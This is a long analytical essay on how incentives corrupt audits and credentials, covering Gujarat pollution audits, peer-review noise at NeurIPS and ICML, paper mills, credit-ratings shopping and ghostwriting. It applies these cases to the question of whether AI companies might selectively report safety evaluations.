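Six months after the last audit, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit is 30. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

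Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because honest reports changed behaviour only where the board was likely to act on them. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 50% above the limit.

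### Why the four changes cannot be separated

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee without any checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Repeat checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency still win business. If auditors had been randomly assigned at the old price, their fees would not have covered the cost of the measurements.

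Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus itself mattered, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at once, so another change at the same time could have caused the rise.

Italy provides a partial test of assigning auditors at random. Mayors used to choose the auditors of their towns' accounts, but between 2012 and 2015 each town switched to a random draw when its auditor's term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that the share of auditors living in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%. Budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mainly because towns collected more property tax.

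*Auditors conflict of interest* (Barone, Conti and colleagues, 2020) studied the same reform and found that reported finances got worse. In towns with little social capital (roughly, trust and civic participation), some statistical signs of invented figures also became rarer. Barone and colleagues suggest that the new auditors stopped accepting flattering accounts. Both studies support the use of independent auditors, but their findings differ on whether surpluses rose or fell. A budget figure can improve because a town is better run, or worsen because its accounts are more honest. The Gujarat evidence is stronger because the colleges measured the pollution themselves.

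Gujarat's board kept random assignment. According to 3ie, which supported the trial, the board's revised rules of January 2015 cited the study. In 2019, large municipalities in Italy regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committees.

### Two committees for the same paper

An honest reviewer can also produce an unreliable credential. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS secretly sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If both had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

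The disagreement is larger among accepted papers. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, and the other committee rejected 50.6% of those. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) described a similar result from a smaller experiment in 2014, so the conference's rapid growth does not seem to have made decisions more random.

Most of the disputed papers were probably of middling quality. When the organisers asked the senior reviewers about these cases, 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline. Some authors also replied only to the more favourable set of reviews, which may have increased the disagreement between the two committees.

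Noise rewards people who submit often. If a paper has a 25% chance each time, its chance of at least one acceptance in three independent tries is

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%.

Real tries are not independent, because a weak paper remains weak. The experiment shows how much this matters. At least one of the two committees accepted 302 of the 882 papers, or 34%, whereas independent decisions would have given 40%. A rejected paper had a 14.9% chance with the other committee. Its chance with a third should be no higher, which puts the total for three tries at no more than

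34.2% + 65.8% × 14.9% ≈ 44%.

That is still nearly twice the chance from a single try, and authors can improve a paper between submissions.

Volume helps even more when the papers differ. Someone who submits 20 hurried papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, can expect two acceptances. A careful researcher who submits two papers, each with a 50% chance, can expect one. A recruiter who counts acceptances would prefer the hurried applicant, although neither has broken any rule. If reviewers never made mistakes, the hurried papers would all be rejected.

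Higher honours are not much more reliable. Each committee picked between 25 and 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight", and only three papers were on both lists. When one committee picked a paper for either honour, the other accepted it in any form 52% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary acceptances. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an employer should not give much weight to a spotlight.

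### Two rules on AI use at ICML

ICML 2026 used hidden traps to catch 506 reviewers who had used AI against the rules. The conference also ran an experiment comparing a ban on language models with a permissive rule that allowed limited uses. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference in scores between the two.

The organisers chose between the two rules at random for only some papers. Authors insisted on the ban for 7,041 papers and got it. The organisers randomly moved 10% of the other 16,877 main-track papers to the ban and left the rest under the permissive rule.

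| | Moved to the ban | Left under the permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The organisers also randomly assigned one of the two rules to 1,920 reviewers who had said either would suit them. On 940 papers with at least one such reviewer under each rule, the average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07. These reviewers were not typical of the conference, since they had no strong preference and reviewed only papers whose authors permitted AI.

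The experiment compared reviewers by the rule they were assigned, and many ignored it. In a sample of the randomised reviewers' reviews, AI-detection software classified 48% of those under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive rule. By that measure, the rule affected AI use in only about one review in eight. Even if AI had shifted the scores in those reviews by half a point, the average score would have moved by about 0.06, which is within the margin of error.

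Reviewers' own accounts suggest a larger difference in behaviour. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5% under the other rule. If the survey is more accurate, the nearly identical scores are stronger evidence that limited AI use does little harm. The traps flagged only 1.5% of reviews written under the ban, so they missed much of the use that reviewers admitted.

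Kim and colleagues found that senior reviewers rated reviews written under the permissive rule slightly higher, but controlling for length removed about half of that advantage. They cite an earlier NeurIPS experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that had been lengthened without adding information. Length could also make safety reports, such as system cards, more impressive to readers.

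### Assigning reviewers by chance

When software simply picks the best total match between reviewers and papers, a reviewer who bids strategically can be almost certain of getting a friend's paper. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed limiting that certainty. Let *S* be the quality of the match between reviewer *r* and paper *p*, and let *M* be 1 if that reviewer gets the paper and 0 otherwise. The organisers set a cap *Q* for each pair, and the software maximises the expected total match,

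E[Σ *S*ᵣₚ*M*ᵣₚ], subject to P(*M*ᵣₚ = 1) ≤ *Q*ᵣₚ.

The software calculates a probability for every reviewer-paper pair, then draws a random assignment according to those probabilities that gives each paper the right number of reviewers. If each probability is capped at 50%, a dishonest reviewer has at most an even chance of getting the paper they want, however they bid. On data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, assignments with this cap kept 90.8% of the best possible match quality.

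The cap is mathematically guaranteed, so it needs no trial. The researchers are less certain how cheats would respond, because they tested the method on past data and a simulated cheat. A larger group of allies could partly defeat it. If six allies are the best matches for a paper with three reviewers, the software can give each of them a 50% chance, and allies will fill all three places. Jecmen and colleagues therefore added a version that prevents two people from the same group, such as one university, from reviewing the same paper. This version works only if the organisers know who belongs to which group.

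### Checking safety claims by lottery

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposed in July that outsiders should try to reproduce or refute a fixed share of important safety claims, chosen by lottery. The lottery would cover claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, and claims used to justify releasing a model. Such checks are rare. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found no independent verification of the main claim in any of them, though the sample was small and he coded it alone.

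The proposal does not set a rate. Suppose companies make 40 qualifying claims in a year and each has a 20% chance of selection, as in Gujarat. The expected number of checks is

40 × 0.20 = 8.

If five of the 40 claims are false, the chance that the lottery picks at least one of them is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If a check detects a false claim only half the time, the chance of exposing at least one falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

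The lottery works less evenly for a single company. One that makes five claims a year would average one check a year, but would have none in about a third of years. With so few claims, checking most of them might be affordable and would leave less to chance.

Navaie argues that a lottery stops companies from avoiding scrutiny by presenting their strongest claims as less important. That seems too optimistic, because a company could keep a claim out of the draw by labelling it exploratory research, so someone else would have to decide which claims qualify. Navaie accepts that a rich company could still produce convincing but empty evidence, and that a company that volunteered alone would bear costs its competitors avoided. He suggests that conferences, funders or regulators make the checks compulsory.

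Brazil's government has already used lotteries to choose municipalities for audits. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020) found in *Audits and the Quality of Government* that audited municipalities then used fewer workers to provide the same level of services.

### How far the results apply to AI companies

The most useful lesson from Gujarat is that the same audit firms reported differently when someone else chose and paid them. AI evaluators could also be tempted to report favorably, since AI companies still choose most of them. But the 80% fall in false reports is a poor guide to how much a similar reform would achieve in AI. Gujarat's auditors competed on price, and some reportedly sold a report for $200 to $300. AI evaluators are fewer and better known, so they have more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues thought auditors in such concentrated markets might behave better, but added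 that recent American history shows these markets still need regulation.

Random assignment would also be harder to arrange. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas perhaps three or four organisations could competently test whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons, few enough that a company could stay on good terms with all of them. Adding less expert organisations to the pool could make the tests worse, since Vannutelli found that Italy's reform worked better where the auditors had more expertise.

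Repeat checks need fewer organisations, but they depend on access. The engineering colleges could visit a plant unannounced and sample the same pipe. To repeat a dangerous-capability test, an evaluator needs the same version of the model, often with its safeguards off. Only the company can supply that, so it would know about the check in advance. An evaluator could test a released model through an ordinary customer account without identifying itself. This would show whether the safeguards work as the system card describes, but not what the model can do without them.

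Disagreements between AI evaluators would also be harder to interpret than those in Gujarat, where the auditors and colleges measured the same chemicals with the same methods. AI evaluators can honestly get different scores because they use different prompts or tools, just as honest NeurIPS committees reached different decisions. Regulators would need to know how much evaluators' scores usually differ before treating a difference as a sign of dishonesty. They could measure this by giving two evaluators the same model and the same instructions.

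Better reports may also affect an AI company's behavior less than a factory's. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants. A regulator that can only impose fines a company can easily afford has much less influence.

The NeurIPS result applies more directly, since researchers at AI companies submit to that conference and recruiters see its acceptances on CVs. The ICML experiment has little bearing on the companies' own reports, because it did not test reviewers who wanted a particular paper to succeed, and a company always has an interest in how its own model scores.

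Researchers could run a trial with AI companies by randomising individual tests instead of whole companies. Ten companies with 20 planned tests each would provide 200 tests. A third party would choose and pay the evaluator for a random half of them, and the company would do so for the rest. A separate team would then repeat a sample from both halves. Results from the same company would tend to be similar, so 200 tests could reveal only a fairly large difference between the halves. Companies would have to agree to take part, so the trial might miss those most likely to game their reports.

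## Which model of incentives fits an AI company

No trial has measured how often AI companies game their safety credentials, but their incentives give some idea of what to expect. The simplest case to work out is a paper mill's customer. Suppose an authorship slot costs *P* and is worth *V* to the buyer as long as nobody finds out. If *q* is the chance of being caught, and getting caught costs the buyer a further *L* on top of the lost credit, buying pays when

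(1 − *q*)*V* > *P* + *qL*.

The formula leaves out conscience, which stops many people from buying at any price.

### The buyer's calculation before and after the IEEE retractions

The first place on the soil fertility paper cost $87. That is an ordinary price, since Times Higher Education's *Price of a scientific article?* (2026) reports that Indian sellers ask between $60 and $140 for first authorship of an IEEE conference paper. Assume that the publication is worth $500 to the buyer, perhaps because it brings a promotion slightly sooner. When *Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published* appeared in August 2026, IEEE had retracted 66 of the 2,062 matched papers, or 3.2%. If that share is the chance of being caught, buying pays as long as

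*L* < (0.968 × $500 − $87) ÷ 0.032 ≈ $12,400.

Many buyers would have risked less than that. But by early November, IEEE had retracted 79% of the papers. The same calculation then gives a limit of about $25, so a purchase that looked like a bargain in August had become a bad one.

Other evidence gives values of *q* between these two. Journalists at *Nature* matched 53 published papers to advertisements, and only five had been retracted, according to Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds*. Abalkina and Kleiner's *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges* cites an estimate that mills have produced 400,000 studies, compared with 56,000 that publishers have retracted or corrected.

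| Papers | Retracted or corrected | *q* | Buying pays if the loss is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE's matched papers, August 2026 | 66 of 2,062 | 3.2% | $12,400 |
| Papers matched by *Nature* | 5 of 53 | 9.4% | $3,900 |
| Estimated output of all mills | 56,000 of 400,000 | 14% | $2,450 |
| IEEE's matched papers, November 2026 | 1,622 of 2,062 | 79% | $25 |

All these figures are rough, because retractions are an imperfect measure of how many buyers are caught. A publisher may suspect a paper but be unable to retract it. Abalkina and Svetlana Kleiner of Springer Nature studied Tanu.pro, a large European mill, and traced 1,517 papers to email addresses the mill had created to submit them. In a sample of 77 from Springer journals, they judged that 20 could not be retracted under COPE's guidelines, because a strange email address was the only evidence against them.

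A retraction can also come too late to take away what the buyer gained. Someone who used a paper to graduate in 2023 probably still has the degree. If the buyer has already collected the full $500, the condition becomes *V* > *P* + *qL*, and even with *q* at 79%, buying pays unless the loss exceeds about $525. The retraction notice also names every co-author, so an employer who reads it still has to find out who paid.

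The 79% is also unusually high because it covers papers that outsiders had already found and reported to IEEE. Across science, publishers retract about two papers in every thousand each year. Sokolov, the Tallinn doctoral student, regards that rate as a measure of "cleanup", according to an Estonian report summarised by Daily Baltic. If the mills had placed another 2,062 papers with IEEE under changed titles and none had been retracted, the chance of being caught would be 39%, and the limit on the loss would rise to about $550.

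Future buyers face different odds again. According to 王, Abalkina told *Nature* that the market is so open that anyone can find offers, buy from them or trace them. Sellers who have read about the October retractions may change more titles and move their offers into private chats, which would protect customers but make new ones harder to recruit.

### What a paper mill needs

The seller has a calculation too. If a mill can collect *R* for all the places on a paper, and a conference accepts the paper with probability *a*, the mill makes money only if

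*aR* > *C*,

where *C* is the cost of writing and submitting it. At about $470 for six places, a mill can spend up to $423 on each paper where nine in ten get in, but only $94 where one in five does. Bribing an editor would not solve the problem at these prices. Richardson and colleagues cite a case in which a mill offered a journal editor $3,000 for every paper accepted, more than six times what the whole IEEE paper would earn.

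Together, the two formulas imply five conditions for the trade:

1. Employers or universities count the credential and seldom read the work. Otherwise a poor paper would have little value, and a reader might notice that the author does not understand it.
2. There are many buyers, so that a seller can fill six places on one paper and keep finding new customers.
3. Supply is cheap. The Russian mill's newer website listed 85 topics in April 2024 and 491 two years later, which would be hard to do if each paper needed an experiment.
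4. The gatekeeper is weak. Abalkina pointed out that IEEE's conference papers do not get the same integrity checks as submissions to its journals.
5. The expected loss, *qL*, is small.

Campbell's law describes how the first condition creates demand. Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a quantitative measure to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and that the measure will then distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a crackdown on crime under President Nixon, which led police to record offences in less serious categories, improving the crime figures but not necessarily making anyone safer.

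Paper-mill advertisements closely follow the measures employers use. Besides Scopus and Web of Science, sellers mention lists that matter only to particular employers, such as Ukraine's "Category B" (in 97 advertisements), a ranking used by Australian business schools (27) and Kazakhstan's approved list (15). Someone outside Ukraine would have no reason to pay for Category B. Richardson calls the mills "businesses operating in the market for reputation manipulation". If that is right, they would sell whatever a new rule rewarded.

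Campbell's law gives a reason to worry about safety credentials too, since regulators and customers increasingly use them to make decisions. But the law is too general to predict how anyone would corrupt them. It applies even when no broker is involved, as when a police officer records a theft as a lesser offence or a company runs an easier test.

### Job seekers, teams and companies

| Condition | Job seeker | Team inside an AI company | AI company |
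|---|---|---|---|
| Counted and seldom read | When recruiters screen many CVs | When managers see only that a test was passed | By many customers, but experts read closely |
| Many buyers | Yes | No | No |
| Cheap supply | At small conferences | Yes, as favours | Yes, from its own staff |
| Weak gatekeeper | At small conferences | When colleagues approve one another's work | Yes, since it publishes its own reports |
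| Small expected loss | For applicants with little to lose | Probably | Uncertain |

Job seekers meet most of the conditions, but the formula suggests that buying is attractive mainly to weak applicants. Suppose a job pays $200,000 a year, and one more paper raises an applicant's chance of getting it from 2% to 3%. Counting only the first year's pay, the paper is worth $2,000. But an applicant who is caught also loses the original 2% chance, worth $4,000. At the median price of $788 for first authorship, buying pays if

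(1 − *q*) × $2,000 > $788 + *q* × $4,000,

which means that *q* must be below about 20%. A technical interview would probably expose more buyers than that. An applicant who had almost no chance to begin with has much less to lose, and the purchase would pay for *q* up to about 60% if the paper added the same $2,000.

These numbers are invented, and they overstate the value of a bought paper because they are based on the assumption that it impresses a recruiter as much as a real one. The cheapest papers the mills sell, at obscure conferences, might add nothing to an application for a safety job. Authorship of a paper at a selective conference would add more, but the mills have trouble supplying it.

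Demand for paper mills does not seem to disappear with seniority. Abalkina and Kleiner compared the people listed as authors on the 77 Tanu.pro papers with those on 77 similar papers that showed no signs of a mill. Professors, department heads and others in top university positions made up 44% of the Tanu.pro group and 30% of the comparison group. Some of the senior people in the Tanu.pro group may not have known about the mill, and some may have been given authorship by the person who paid. Either way, it would be a mistake to look for inflated credentials only among students and junior staff.

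For a team inside an AI company, *P* is a favour that it will have to return, and the gatekeeper may be the colleague who returns it. This makes the trade easy to arrange. The trade also stays small, because a team deals with perhaps five or ten others and does not need a business that finds customers among strangers. The more serious risk is that two teams approve each other's tests, which resembles a collusion ring more than a paper mill.

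The paper mill model fits AI companies themselves least well, because they write their own reports and have nothing to buy from a mill. Only a dozen or so firms publish detailed system cards, too few to support a market with advertisements and price lists. The reports also get close readers, such as the six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, while most papers at a small conference are never read that closely.

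A large company may also lose far more than an individual if it is caught. Take a company with $500 million in annual revenue, and suppose that an unfavourable test result would delay a release by 30 days and cost it a tenth of its revenue for that time, about $4.1 million. Leaving the result out costs almost nothing, so *P* is close to zero and the omission pays when

*q* < *V* ÷ (*V* + *L*).

If the only penalty were SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, leaving the result out would be profitable unless the chance of exposure exceeded 80%. If exposure also cost the company $100 million in lawsuits and lost customers, leaving it out would be profitable only if the chance of exposure were below about 4%. The company's honesty would therefore depend much more on its reputation than on the fine. Nobody yet knows how much exposure would damage that reputation, because no court has ruled that a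 frontier AI company published a misleading safety report.

Omitted results are also less likely to be exposed than forged ones. A forgery could come out if an outsider repeats the test or an employee talks, while an omission leaves nothing in the report for an outsider to check. A company that cares about its reputation would therefore find omitting results much safer than forging them, which is a good reason to look for a model built around omission.

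### Ratings shopping

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a bond is to be repaid, and the company that issues the bond usually pays for the rating. In ratings shopping, the issuer gets ratings from several agencies and publishes only the best. In Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp's model of this practice, *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), the published ratings are too high even though every agency is honest.

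Skreta and Veldkamp wanted to explain why ratings had become inflated only shortly before the financial crisis, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. Their answer was that the assets had become more complex. Suppose two agencies rate the same bond without bias, and each makes a random error with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the higher rating exceeds the true one on average by

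σ ÷ √π ≈ 0.56σ.

For a simple bond, σ might be a fifth of a grade, so the bias is about a tenth of a grade and a second opinion is hardly worth the fee. σ might be two grades for a complicated bundle of mortgages, which makes the bias more than one grade and gives the issuer a good reason to shop. Investors could correct for the bias if they knew how many opinions the issuer had bought, but in the model they take the published rating at face value.

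AI safety evaluations look more like the bundle of mortgages. Even on standard benchmarks, organisations often report quite different scores for the same AI system, and a test for scheming leaves evaluators more room to disagree than a test with an answer key. The model predicts that published results will be most inflated where measurement is hardest. The paper-mill model doesn't predict this, because a mill's customer gains as much from a paper on an easy question as from one on a hard question.

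Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro added dishonest agencies in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). In their model, an agency can exaggerate a rating to win the issuer's business, but it risks its reputation if the investment fails. A simplified version of the agency's choice resembles the buyer's formula. If the fee is *F*, the chance of exposure is *d* and the agency's future business is worth *B*, exaggerating pays when

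*F* > *dB*.

With a fee of $500,000 and future business worth $5 million, an agency would exaggerate if it thought the chance of exposure was below 10%. Failures are rarer in a boom, so that chance falls and ratings become less reliable just when more investors trust them. An AI evaluator might face a similarly low chance of exposure during a period without serious accidents.

Bolton and colleagues also found that competition between agencies can make matters worse, because it gives issuers more opinions to choose from. The same arithmetic applies as when picking the best of many scores. With two honest evaluators, the best result is too high by 0.56σ on average, and with five, the most that Connecticut may approve for its trial, by 1.16σ. Licensing more AI evaluators could therefore increase the bias unless someone other than the company chooses among them or every result becomes public.

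This model fits AI companies well, though not completely. Kalkar and colleagues describe companies that "rush to ink agreements with their chosen evaluators". They also warn against applying a finding about one version of an AI model to the developer or the brand, a mistake that would make a single good evaluation much more valuable to a company. But rating agencies use a common scale, which makes it easy to shop for the best rating, while AI evaluators often answer different questions.

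Ratings shopping has not been documented at a frontier AI company in the strict sense of commissioning several outside evaluations and burying the worst. The model does, however, make predictions that someone with access to the contracts could check:

- Some commissioned evaluations would never appear, and the missing ones would be less favourable than those published.
- Companies would be less likely to rehire an evaluator after a harsh report.
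- The same evaluator would report more problems when a regulator had chosen it.

Duflo and colleagues found the third pattern among pollution auditors in Gujarat. None of the three would require a false author, a fake experiment or an advertisement.

### Ghostwritten drug papers

Pharmaceutical companies have also used medical ghostwriting, in which the company pays for the article, whereas a paper mill charges the named author. The company's staff or a hired agency writes the article, and an academic signs it as the author. The company benefits because doctors trust a professor more than a manufacturer. The academic gets a publication, and sometimes a fee, for much less work than writing an article.

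The best evidence came from lawsuits over Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. Joseph Ross and colleagues examined documents from the litigation in *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib* (2008). They found that Merck employees had prepared papers on clinical trials, alone or with publishing companies, and then recruited academics, who were often listed as first or second author. For review articles, the recruited academic was commonly the only listed author.

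Ross and colleagues then checked whether published articles disclosed Merck's funding. Of 24 articles on clinical trials, 22 disclosed the company's financial support, but only 36 of 72 review articles disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or payments to the author. Hiding the company's role may have been more useful in reviews, because they interpret the evidence for doctors and contain no new data for a critic to check.

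*The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) describes a similar system for hormone therapy. The drug company Wyeth paid the firm DesignWrite $20,000 for each review article, more than forty times what a mill could earn from the IEEE paper. For that price, Wyeth got writing good enough to get past the editors of serious journals. Detectors trained on nonsense phrases or odd combinations of authors would be very unlikely to find such articles.

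An AI company could similarly draft a paper arguing that its safeguards are adequate, invite a professor to comment and list the professor as first author. Company staff and academics write many honest papers together, and this one would differ only in how much the professor had contributed. There is demand for outside voices. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of Americans would trust "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails for AI.

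The three models therefore send an investigator to different places.

| | Paper mill | Ratings shopping | Ghostwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A ghostwriter or software | An outside evaluator | Company staff or a hired agency |
| Who pays | The person who wants the credit | The company under evaluation | The company that benefits from the article |
| Quality of the work | Usually poor | Can be high | Usually competent |
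| What misleads readers | The author list | The missing evaluations | The hidden origin of the text |
| Where to look | Advertisements and patterns in author lists | Contracts and unpublished reports | Drafts, emails and payments |

Ratings shopping is the best starting point for understanding outside evaluations of a company's models, because it requires only that the company can choose its evaluator and decide what to publish, and companies can do both. Ghostwriting applies only to papers that present an academic as independent of the company. Neither model covers tests that a company runs and reports itself, where it can select the results on its own. The paper-mill model is still useful for understanding job applicants, and as a warning about any scheme that rewards companies for the number of evaluations they pass.

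### Exaggerated dangers and published failures

All these models assume that a company wants to look safe. A common objection is that it may prefer to look dangerous, because a model that can break into computers or design a pathogen must also be powerful. That may attract investors and customers, and alarmed legislators may pass rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

The objection is partly right, and it shows that *V* depends on the audience. But investors and regulators both want to hear that the company has the model under control. A company could therefore gain by exaggerating both what its model can do and how well its safeguards work. Paper mills have no equivalent, since their customers have no use for a paper that makes them look worse to anyone.

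However, exaggerating danger can also hurt a company, because a high risk rating under its own safety framework can require stronger safeguards and delay a release. A company would gain most from a dramatic warning that triggered no new duties, such as an executive's remark in an interview. Formal risk ratings are probably less inflated, and a company close to a threshold has reason to understate the danger. An investigator should check claims about abilities separately from claims about safeguards, because if both are exaggerated, averaging them could make the reporting look balanced.

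A few published unflattering results tell readers very little about whether a company is honest, which weakens another objection, that a dishonest company would hide such results. Suppose an honest company and a selective one each have ten bad results. The honest company publishes all of them, and the selective one publishes each with a probability of one in five. The selective company will still publish at least one about 89% of the time.

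A reader might initially think the honest and selective companies are equally likely to have written the report. Finding a bad result in it should raise the probability that the honest company wrote it only from 50% to 53%. A report with no bad results would be far more informative, because in this example only the selective company could have written it.

Economists have a stronger argument for expecting honesty. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that a seller who can prove a product's quality may be forced to disclose it. Sellers with the best results publish them. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers are worse than average, so the better of those publish too, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from publishing.

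The argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has a result to disclose. Readers of a system card usually don't know how many tests the company ran, so they can't tell a hidden failure from a test that was never run. If the company listed its tests in advance, readers would count any result missing from the final report against it.
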